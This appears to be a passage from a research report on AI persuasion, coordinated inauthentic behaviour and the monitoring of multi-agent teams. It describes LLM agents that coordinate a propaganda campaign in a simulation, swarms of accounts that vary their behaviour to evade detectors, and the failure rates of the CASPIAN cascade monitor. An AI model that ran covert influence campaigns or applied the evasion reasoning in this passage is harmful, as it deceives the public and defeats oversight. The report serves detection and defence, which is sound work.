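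Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 in the earlier trials, which measured average movement on a scale. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on a scale changes sides on a yes-or-no question, but their score rises by only 2 points.

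The covert effect may be small because the topic rarely came up or because each argument did little to move the user. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. An analyst should estimate exposure and effect separately, using logs to count the relevant conversations and a trial to measure how much each one changes users' views.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise contrasts strong results in trials with a lack of evidence from real politics. This argument is reasonable for large effects, but small ones could easily go unnoticed. Reliably detecting a 1-percentage-point difference on a yes-or-no question takes about 39,000 people in each group if their views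 weren't measured beforehand.

### Advice at work

People who work with an agent all day have much more exposure to it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference used a coding agent to evaluate a programme and recommend what to do with it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent argued for that option honestly, but the specialists did not know its preference had been assigned.

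The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so they were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose a given option when the agent favoured it. This difference is a direct estimate of the edge's weight for such decisions, and it is far higher than the weights for political opinions. The agent also influenced analysts who already had a view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 60% of stated preferences changed when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed.

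The agent also had a preferred final recommendation, which had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 points. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the choices between expanding and ending the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This suggests that much of the agent's influence on the conclusion came through the analysis. Testing only the direct effect on the recommendation would underestimate that influence.

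Asking the specialists who had influenced them would have been a poor way to measure the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a sound argument for a defensible option is not the same as giving up one's judgement. A high weight is useful when the agent is correct. But the same article describes five experiments, with 3,132 people, in which the AI's hints were deliberately wrong. People said "I don't know" much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

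The supplier team could run a similar trial. Whenever two options are equally defensible, such as comparing prices over one year or three, a coin flip would decide which one the coordinator recommends. If the weight is near 0.7, about ten decisions each way should be enough to detect it.

### One source for many people

Even a small weight can matter when the same advice reaches everyone. Suppose 10,000 people each consult an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. If they all have different advisers who make independent mistakes, about 1,000 people get bad advice, and the number will rarely fall outside 940 to 1,060. If they all share one adviser that gives everyone the same answer, either nobody gets bad advice or all 10,000 do. The average is 1,000 either way, so a trial that measures only the average effect can't distinguish the two cases. Real chatbots fall in between because their answers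 vary.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave a random subset up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. If millions of households received this advice in the same month, they could all cut spending at the same time without influencing one another.

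Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A map with a single node for "AI" would hide this difference and how many people use each model.

A common source also makes it hard to keep a trial's control group unexposed, because its members may already have picked up the model's views from colleagues, articles or their own chatbots. The trial therefore measures only the additional effect of one more conversation.

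### Words that spread from chatbots to speech

Researchers have studied a model's accumulated influence on a whole population by looking for words the model uses especially often. Written text is poor evidence because a chatbot may have written it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated) instead used 737,083 hours of podcasts, after removing episodes that a classifier judged to be scripted.

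For each word, the researchers calculated the share of each month's podcast episodes that contained it. To estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%.

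Two checks help separate this from ordinary changes in language. The words that ChatGPT favoured most also tended to increase most in use, and 28 of the top 36 became more common. Yakura and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT came out. The average effect was close to zero.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. The reversal coincided with the free release of a newer model, GPT-4o, and with growing awareness that the word was typical of chatbots. People may have started to avoid it, in which case the influence changed direction. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

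Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used a simpler comparison. In 22 million words from 17 podcasts, 20 words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. But they chose words that earlier work had already found to be increasing in use, so a fashion unrelated to AI could produce the same pattern, and they leave open whether AI was the cause. Synonyms are also an imperfect comparison, because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less, which is why Yakura and colleagues avoided them.

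Neither study measures the weight of a single edge, since a podcast host may have picked up "delve" from another host rather than from a chatbot. To measure direct influence, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". A few minutes later, with the chatbot gone, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The gap is large, but people have no reason to resist switching from "cup" to "mug", so the result is a poor guide to how easily a chatbot changes opinions.

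### From people back to models

People influence models through the text they write and the ratings they give to a model's answers. Models' overuse of "delve" seems to come mainly from ratings. According to a review of the evidence in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), neither the models' design nor their training text explains the overuse, but the pattern is consistent with training on human feedback. If ratings are the cause, the raters' preferences affected the vocabulary of many people they had never met. Anderson and colleagues note that raters' preferences may differ from those of the intended users.

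These edges are easier to test than the ones that lead to people, because developers can retrain a model. An analyst could train a small open model with and without one group's ratings and compare the results. This form of replay may not predict what would happen in a much larger model.

A feedback loop forms if people take on a model's bias and the model then learns from them. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a deliberately biased AI. Their own views moved towards the AI's, more than when they read similar suggestions as fixed text. Warnings before or after the task did not help. The experiment covers only the first half of the loop, because no model learned from the essays.

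A feedback loop between people and models does not always amplify a bias. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models. People and models both used the word less after it became conspicuous. A subtle political slant might attract less attention, so it could last longer.

### How many agents help a mixed group

Adding agents to a group of people can improve cooperation up to a point and then reduce it. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) shows this mathematically and in simulations. In the simplest version of its model, people can give each neighbour a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to themselves, and they tend to copy others who do well. Bots occupy random positions in the network. *Reciprocating* bots help only people who cooperate, while *neutral* bots do nothing.

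If everyone has *k* neighbours, cooperation becomes more common than selfishness in the long run when the share of reciprocating bots exceeds

(k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

In the simulated example, *k* is 4 and the cost is two sevenths of the benefit, so reciprocating bots have to make up about 5% of the network. Neutral bots also work, but they have to make up about 17%. They help by separating cooperative people from those who would exploit them, but too many bots also separate cooperative people from one another. Cooperation was highest when bots made up about 40% to 50% of the network.

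These percentages should not guide the design of a real team. In the theory, bots follow a fixed rule and people respond only to how well others are doing, whereas real people may also trust, resent or argue with an agent. But the theory suggests testing several mixes of agents and people. In the road-choice experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, agents had long trips in groups of 15 agents and 5 people. That result alone can't show how many agents it takes for the problem to begin, so a follow-up could keep the group at 20 and vary the number of agents from 0 to 20.

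### A model of the whole loop

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* combines influence in both directions. It tracks the average *distortion* of people's beliefs, meaning how far they are from the truth, and the distortion of an AI system's output. Zero means fully accurate. In each round, the following happens:

1. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other.
2. Resharing and ranking algorithms multiply the distortion in what people tell each other by α.
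3. A filter removes a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches anyone.
4. People forget or correct a share δ of the distortion they have received.
5. The AI retrains, keeping a weight γ on its old distortion and putting the rest on society's.

Society's distortion *e* and the AI's distortion *q* therefore change as follows:

next e = m × e + b × q, where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

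next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

Errors die out if the spectral radius of this pair of equations is below 1. As long as the AI retrains at all, this simplifies to

m + b < 1

To see why, suppose society and the AI both have a distortion of 1. Society's next distortion is *m* + *b*. If that is below 1, society improves, and the AI follows when it retrains. The retraining weight γ affects how quickly this happens but not whether it does.

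Suppose α is 1.5, people correct 20% of distortion (δ = 0.2) and get 30% of their information from AI (μ = 0.3). Then *m* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.84. Without a filter, *b* is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the total of 1.08 means that errors grow. Filtering must remove at least a third of the AI's distortion to stop this. The table shows society's distortion if the AI starts at 1, society starts at 0 and γ is 0.5:

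| Share filtered | m + b | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 20 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 4.71 |
| One third | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One half | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The equations are an approximation for small distortions, so the 4.71 shows that errors keep growing but is not a realistic forecast.

In this example, more AI use makes society more stable because the model amplifies what people tell each other but not what the AI tells them. If people got only 20% of their information from AI, the filter would have to remove 75% of its distortion, but if they got 50% from AI, no filter would be necessary. If platforms amplified both equally, then without a filter, the amount of AI use would not affect stability.

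*AI Contagion in Social Networks* concludes that greater reliance on AI requires more filtering, provided that society would be stable without AI. But under that condition, its formula for the required filtering always gives a negative number, which means no filter is needed. In this model, AI can't destabilise a society that would otherwise be stable. The paper's warning about feedback may still be right, but its equations don't support this policy conclusion.

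The pattern of links doesn't affect the stability condition either, because each person's attention adds up to 1 however they divide it. But errors fade more slowly in a society of separate clusters, and errors from central sources have more influence on the long-run average.

Nobody appears to have measured α, δ or κ for a real population. Developers may know roughly how much new text they use in retraining, but γ instead describes how much of the old distortion survives. Only loose proxies exist for μ. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 and modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers. These figures describe what researchers write, not where people get their information.

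The missing measurements matter because small changes in their values can reverse the result. If people corrected 30% of distortion instead of 20%, *m* + *b* would fall from 1.08 to about 0.95, and errors would die out without any filter.

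## Detecting coordinated manipulation

A campaign can make a fringe claim look popular by having hundreds of accounts repeat it as if independently. When accounts work together to deceive other users, researchers call it *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*. Coordination and deception can also occur separately. Fans may openly agree to flood a hashtag, and a person running a single fake account deceives people without coordinating with anyone. Network analysis is much better at finding coordination than deception. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), attempts to distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination had only limited success.

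### Linking accounts that act alike

Each account in a careful campaign may look normal, so investigators search for accounts that resemble one another too closely. Most studies follow a procedure that goes back to *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, by Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021):

1. Choose a trace of behaviour, such as sharing the same web link, posting similar text or re-sharing the same post within a minute.
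2. Draw an edge between every two accounts that share the trace.
3. Weight the edge by how unlikely the match is.
4. Remove the weak edges.
5. Look for clusters among the accounts that remain.
6. Inspect the clusters by hand.

The result is a *co-action network*. Its edges show similar behaviour, which is neither contact nor influence.

The weights usually favour rare items. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give an item the weight ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among a million accounts, a web link shared by ten gets a weight of 11.5, and one shared by half gets 1.1. When two accounts share a link, its weight is counted once for each account and the two are multiplied, so sharing the rare link adds about 110 times as much to their similarity as sharing the common one.

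The filter in step 4 can be very strict. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the strongest 0.001% of edges among 49,333 accounts, which left 542 accounts in 11 groups. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also removes accounts that are not central in the similarity network, to avoid accusing ordinary users. Both filters make manual inspection practical, but they will miss campaign members who contribute only occasionally.

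Timing is harder to handle because no single time window suits every kind of action. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives a match less weight as the time between the two actions grows, at different rates for re-shares, hashtags, mentions and links. The paper compares 20 methods on 26 campaigns that platforms had exposed. Its combined model ranked best on a score that rewards large, accurate clusters, while methods that counted only re-shares within 10, 30 or 60 seconds all ranked in the lower half.

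### When a rare match is only chance

Suppose a million accounts each share 20 of 10,000 links, chosen at random. Two accounts will have 20 × 20/10,000 = 0.04 links in common on average, so a pair with five in common looks highly suspicious. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs:

| Links in common | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2.8 in 10 billion | 140 |
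| 6 or more | 1.1 in a trillion | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | 3 in a quadrillion | 0.0015 |

An analyst who flagged every pair with five links in common would accuse about 280 innocent accounts. Requiring seven solves the problem here, but only because all links are equally popular. If each account instead took half of its 20 links from the 100 most popular ones, two accounts would have about one link in common on average, and the probability of five or more would rise to about 1 in 1,300. About 375 million pairs would then share five or more links by chance.

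Very active accounts cause the same problem. Silva and colleagues address both problems with a null model that keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity but shuffles who shared what. In data on a Cuban campaign, they found two pairs of accounts whose hashtag similarity was almost the same, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The null model produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but over 90% of the time for the more active pair, so the more active pair's similarity was no evidence of coordination.

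### How well detection works

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine campaigns, using re-shares, hashtags and links together. The best version ranked a campaign account as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Results ranged from nearly 100% for a Venezuelan campaign to 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. Many accounts were too inactive to score. In another Iranian campaign, only 227 of 2,519 had enough activity.

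The most thorough recent evaluation is *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), which covers 26 campaigns and seven kinds of action. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, it measures the typical time between their actions, then calculates how often a null model would produce a gap that short. It compares four null models, the simplest of which spreads actions evenly over the whole period. The other three preserve each account's active period, its daily rhythm, or the times when an item was popular.

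Its best result was a median F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 earlier methods. (F1 is 1 if the flagged accounts are exactly those in the campaign and 0 if none of the flagged accounts are in it.) That score came from one of 28 combinations of action type and null model, ten of which beat all the earlier methods. The algorithm was also given the number of campaign accounts to look for, which a real investigator would not have.

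Iannucci and colleagues also found dense clusters almost everywhere, including where they had failed to find the campaign. With the null model that keeps daily rhythms, 51 cases were too weak to detect according to their theory. A search still found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them, but only 15 of those clusters contained more campaign accounts than a random selection would. In the example with random links, by contrast, three accounts would almost never all match one another. Real accounts form clusters because they share interests, news sources and working hours, so a dense cluster alone is not evidence of coordination.

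Surprisingly, the two simplest null models were the best at detecting the campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues suspect the test data explains this. The ordinary accounts came from searches for the same hashtags and dates, with at most 100 posts each, so their timing may differ from the campaign accounts' for reasons unrelated to coordination. The labels also come from platforms, which may have missed the best-hidden campaigns. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models would detect a new campaign.

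### Ten AI operators among forty ordinary agents

All of these campaigns took place on social media used by people. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined what AI operators would do by simulating a platform like X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators that had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

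The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a joint plan. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
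| Operators' re-shares that were of other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Possible edges present among operators | 74% | 89% | 89% | – |
| Share of those edges that were mutual | 56% | 68% | 65% | – |
| Similarity of posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Knowing their teammates made the operators almost as coordinated as joint planning did. Ordinary agents also re-shared the operators' posts more, an average of 0.75 times per post in the first condition, 1.02 when the operators knew their teammates and 1.19 when they planned together. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents.

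Knowing the teammates' names may not have been enough to produce the effect. Orlando and colleagues write that the operators received no guidelines on how to coordinate, but their appendix describes the second prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Those instructions may account for some of the effect. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that adds only the names would settle this.

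Several signs revealed the operators. They mostly re-shared one another's posts, although only 18% of the other agents were operators. They also re-shared the same posts, wrote similar ones and formed a dense group with many mutual edges. But they already did much of this when they knew only the goal. Their posts had a similarity of 0.89 before they knew of any teammates, and joint planning added just 0.02, while re-sharing and mutual edges changed more. Similar text can therefore reveal that agents have similar instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether they are working together.

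The operators also had no reason to hide, because nobody told them to avoid detection and no detector removed those that looked suspicious. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same signs would reveal a campaign that was trying to evade detection.

### Accounts that vary their behaviour

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that such campaigns will be much harder to find. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal with varied tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

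Current methods for detecting coordinated manipulation look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. Older bots were easy to catch because they copied and pasted, but an AI agent can give each account its own slang, interests and posting rhythm, and can test which versions escape removal. Attackers could also train a swarm of agents to reproduce the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement.

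This is convincing for pairs of accounts but less so for large groups. In the example with random links, suppose one operator controls 1,000 of the million accounts and wants to promote 1,000 links. The operator gives each account a random 20 of them, so two of these accounts share 0.4 links on average. Only about 12 of their 499,500 pairs share five or more, and these would be hard to distinguish from the 140 pairs that do so by chance. A threshold of seven would probably catch none. But the group as a whole has about 200,000 matches, compared with only 20,000 expected by chance. An investigator who already suspected these accounts, perhaps because they all registered in the same week, could easily confirm the pattern.

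Finding the group without such a lead is harder, but larger groups are again easier to find. Iannucci and colleagues calculate how closely a group's members must match for a fast algorithm to detect it. Among 10,000 accounts, members of a group of 50 must match so closely that unconnected accounts would match at least as well only about 5% of the time. For a group of 200, that figure can be as high as about 26%. These percentages are geometric means over all pairs in the group, and unconnected accounts would average 37%. An operator can therefore stay hidden by using fewer accounts or making them less alike, but both limit how much the accounts can amplify one message.

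Combining several kinds of action should also help, because coordinated accounts would find it hard to vary all of them at once. In theory, seven equally informative kinds would reduce the signal needed for detection by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The gain was smaller in the 26 campaigns, where pairs of accounts overlapped in only 1.3 of the seven kinds on average and different members specialised in different actions.

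Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection is an arms race, and want platforms to run detectors continuously, with public audits. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and share findings. Approved researchers would analyse limited, privacy-preserving data in a secure environment, and the observatory would combine their results with investigative journalism and whistleblower reports. An impartial international body would examine claims in serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to impose penalties.

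The observatory's main advantage would be this mix of evidence, since better access to posts alone would not show who controls an account. Its main weakness is that platforms hold most of the necessary data. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary cooperation will be enough, because fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

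### What recent campaigns achieved

The evidence that such campaigns change opinions is much weaker than the evidence that they exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the operation relied on people to do work that AI makes far cheaper, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

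In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay consider the current concerns overblown. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* makes the same case at greater length, arguing that the large effects widely predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that mass persuasion is inherently difficult. This is a good reason to doubt dramatic forecasts, but a weaker reply to the swarm argument, because the 2024 campaigns were not run by autonomous swarms. The trials described earlier found that AI can persuade people in a long conversation, but a campaign first has to get their attention.

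In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that they had found no clear evidence of autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI provides translation, variety and volume.

KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a month-old account on X posted two fraudulent videos, probably made with AI, about a US Senate candidate. A network of 15 suspected bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos again, and other accounts then shared these posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within a day. Several research groups attributed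 the operation to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for staged videos.

But manipulators can inflate view counts. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a different Russian-linked network, Matryoshka, whose videos could gain 200,000 views in an hour and then no more. One had 155,300 views, two likes and no re-shares. An analyst who used views to measure exposure would greatly overestimate this network's reach.

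The number of posts can also mislead. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six midterm races and linked roughly one in nine to inauthentic accounts. But UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* also reports that Cyabra found real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, and that there was no evidence the activity changed any votes.

Running many accounts is getting cheaper. In The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, a co-founder of the advertising startup Doublespeed estimates that a post by an AI-generated influencer costs $1 to $3. Marcus notes in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that Doublespeed offers to control thousands of accounts from physical devices to make the accounts appear human. That would defeat detectors that look for signs of automation, but the accounts would still have to share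 whatever they were promoting.

### Fans, activists and copies of one model

When campaigns are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than campaign accounts. Suppose one catches 95% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If 1,000 of a million accounts belong to a campaign, it flags 950 of them and 9,990 innocent accounts, so over 90% of its flags are wrong. Test data can hide this problem if campaign accounts are overrepresented in it. In one of Silva and colleagues' datasets, 86% of the accounts left after filtering belonged to the campaign.

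The false accusations would also tend to fall on people who share an interest. Fans promote the same song on the day of its release, and activists often agree on a hashtag, a time and a suggested text. Political supporters re-share the same speeches without any plan. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model doesn't account for such common interests.

The best safeguard against wrongly finding coordination is to compare the suspected accounts with similar accounts that nobody suspects. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) used traces such as shared links and similar text to re-examine claims that different states had coordinated their campaigns on Twitter. Iannucci and colleagues report that once they included ordinary accounts for comparison, there was no statistical evidence that the states had worked together.

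AI agents suspected of coordinating should be compared with unconnected copies of the same model that have similar instructions, because a shared model can make agents act alike. If thousands of people ask their assistants to comment on a proposed law, the comments may look like the work of one campaign. In the USC experiment, ordinary agents on the same model had a similarity of about 0.62, compared with 0.89 for operators that had the same instructions and no information about teammates. This suggests that instructions mattered more than the model, although the experiment tested only one model.

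Manipulators can also exploit false accusations. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could discredit opponents by calling them bots, and that swarms could report real users in bulk. They want platforms to disclose when they flag an account and provide a way to correct mistakes.

### Evidence beyond the graph

The operators who knew only the goal show why similarity can't settle the matter. They never planned anything together, yet they all served one campaign. A thousand fans might behave much the same way. The difference is that one party controls the operators and conceals this, which a co-action network can't show. An analyst therefore needs different evidence for each claim:

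| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The accounts act alike | More matches than a null model with the same activity and popularity produces |
| Common interests or a common model do not explain it | More matches than among comparable accounts or unconnected copies of the model |
| One party controls them | Registration, payment or device records, instructions, or internal documents |
| They deceive people | False identities or concealed sponsorship |
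| They changed opinions or behaviour | A comparison with similar people who were not exposed |

Classifying a cluster as manipulation requires the first four. The fifth concerns how much harm the campaign did, and it isn't required because a manipulative campaign can still fail.

Strong evidence of control doesn't have to depend on how similar the posts are. For example, UPI's *U.S. foils Russian AI-enhanced bot farm of nearly 1k X accounts* (2024) reports that 968 accounts, many of which posed as Americans, had been registered through private email servers tied to two domain names, which the Justice Department seized. Prosecutors said that leaders of the state broadcaster RT had developed the bot farm and that Russia's Federal Security Service ran it.

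The evidence in the Storm-1516 case is more mixed. The new account claimed to be in the United States, but X flagged that it might be disguising its location. The three large accounts had spread the group's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Payment is therefore plausible, but the report doesn't show that anyone paid them for this video. The attribution rests largely on the group's usual methods, such as putting AI-generated faces on real actors, and another group could imitate those methods.

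The purpose of fake accounts can be unclear even when the deception is obvious. The Decoder describes at least 304 fake pro-Trump influencers on TikTok, some of which used identical wording, pictures and sound effects. TikTok considers them spammers seeking engagement and says there is no sign of a covert influence operation. Spam and a covert influence operation could each explain the clusters of matching accounts, and telling them apart would require evidence about who runs the accounts and how they make money.

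A firm can usually settle such questions about its own agents by checking their instructions, but outsiders often can't establish anything beyond the second row of the table. They can still report that a set of accounts act more alike than ordinary accounts do, publish the comparison they used, and ask the platform to check the registration records before anyone names the accounts' owners.

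## Detecting a cascade in progress and tracing its source

Detecting a cascade in progress is a different task from tracing its source afterwards. In the supplier team, an alarm about the false safety certificate helps only if it comes before the person acts on the memo, so a monitor has to work with what the agents have produced so far. An investigator can wait, read the whole log and rerun parts of it. An alarm can be useful without identifying the source, because the operator can pause the team.

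### How CASPIAN raises an alarm

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, present a monitor of the same name that checks for a cascade after every turn of a team's work:

1. It sorts the log into four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results, and runtime behaviour such as delays and errors.
2. For each ordered pair of agents and each channel, it predicts the receiver's behaviour from the receiver's own past. It then measures how closely the unexplained part follows the sender's output, which is a fast approximation of transfer entropy.
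3. It adds the channels together to get one matrix of influence for the turn.
4. It divides each entry by the square root of the sender's total outgoing influence times the receiver's total incoming influence, so that busy agents don't dominate.
5. It calculates the matrix's two largest singular values and compares them with those of the previous turn.

Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern of influence, in which certain senders act on certain receivers. CASPIAN defines the *gap* as 1 minus the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. The gap is 1 when all influence follows a single pattern and 0 when the two strongest patterns are equally strong.

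The warning signs are that the largest value grows, the sum of the two values grows, and the gap narrows. CASPIAN raises the alarm immediately if influence has also shifted abruptly or spread across channels, provided that some path through the team is strong at every link. Otherwise it waits for a number of turns equal to 1 divided by the gap, rounded up, and then raises the alarm if the warning signs were present in at least half of those turns and influence shifted or spread in at least one.

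### Why the gap should narrow

Healthy work often follows one pattern, such as a coordinator giving instructions to everyone else. More work makes this pattern stronger but doesn't add another. In a cascade, agents that have picked up a claim start to influence others themselves, which creates a second pattern. The supplier team shows the difference:

| Who influences whom | Largest value | Second value | Gap |
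|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator influences the other four | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordinator influences them twice as strongly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordinator and search agent each influence everyone else | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone influences everyone else | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator and the other four influence each other | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the search agent starts to influence everyone, the gap falls from 1 to 0.5, the change CASPIAN is designed to detect. But if all five then influence each other equally, the gap widens to 0.75. The gap is 0 in a healthy star where the members and the coordinator influence each other equally. It therefore depends on the topology as well as on whether there is a cascade.

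This was apparently not a serious problem in the teams that Venkatesh and colleagues tested. The gap stayed wide in healthy runs but shrank by 59% in attacks that spread through messages and by 85% in attacks that coordinated several agents. The researchers designed CASPIAN to work without healthy runs for calibration, but an operator should still record some to learn what gap is normal for the team.

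The published formulas are also less selective than the description suggests. If the totals in step 4 come from the same matrix, the division fixes the largest singular value at 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so that value is almost useless for detecting growing strength. Any change in the gap passes the test for an abrupt shift. As written, the formulas require little more than a narrowing gap and one strong path for an immediate alarm. The released code may work differently, so anyone adopting the method would need to check it.

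### How often an alarm is right

Venkatesh and colleagues tested 727 scenarios, of which 558 contained an attack and 169 were harmless. They ran each one in four frameworks, which gave 2,908 runs. They then set each detector's threshold so that 5% of harmless runs triggered it. In the AutoGen framework, the share of attacks caught was:

| Detector | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, which filters single messages | 28% |
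| BlindGuard, the best rival graph method | 65% |
| A language model that reads the complete log afterwards | 71% |
| CASPIAN | 87% |

CASPIAN caught 79% across all the frameworks but 61% with only the message channel, which is a good reason to log the other channels too.

The 87% figure uses the highest score each run reached at any point, so it is not quite a live result. The live version caught 79% of the AutoGen attacks within five turns, but the paper doesn't report its false-alarm rate. For the LLM Debate framework, the paper reports 84% in one comparison and 72% to 76% in another. The 5% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to about eight of the 169 harmless runs in each framework, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

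Even if both figures hold, most alarms will be false when cascades are rare, as with detectors of coordinated campaigns. This table shows what would happen in 10,000 runs:

| Runs with a cascade | Cascades caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 868 | 450 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 87 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 1.7% |

In the test itself, more than three quarters of the scenarios were attacks, so about 98% of alarms would have been right.

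Even if CASPIAN caught every cascade, the share of correct alarms in the last row would rise only from 1.7% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, CASPIAN would have to raise false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 healthy runs. To demonstrate a rate that low, an operator would need roughly 3,400 healthy runs in a row without a false alarm.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found the same problem with a monitor for *silent failures*, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without reporting an error. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of the alarms were correct when 5% of runs failed, but only 6% of them were correct when 1% of runs failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

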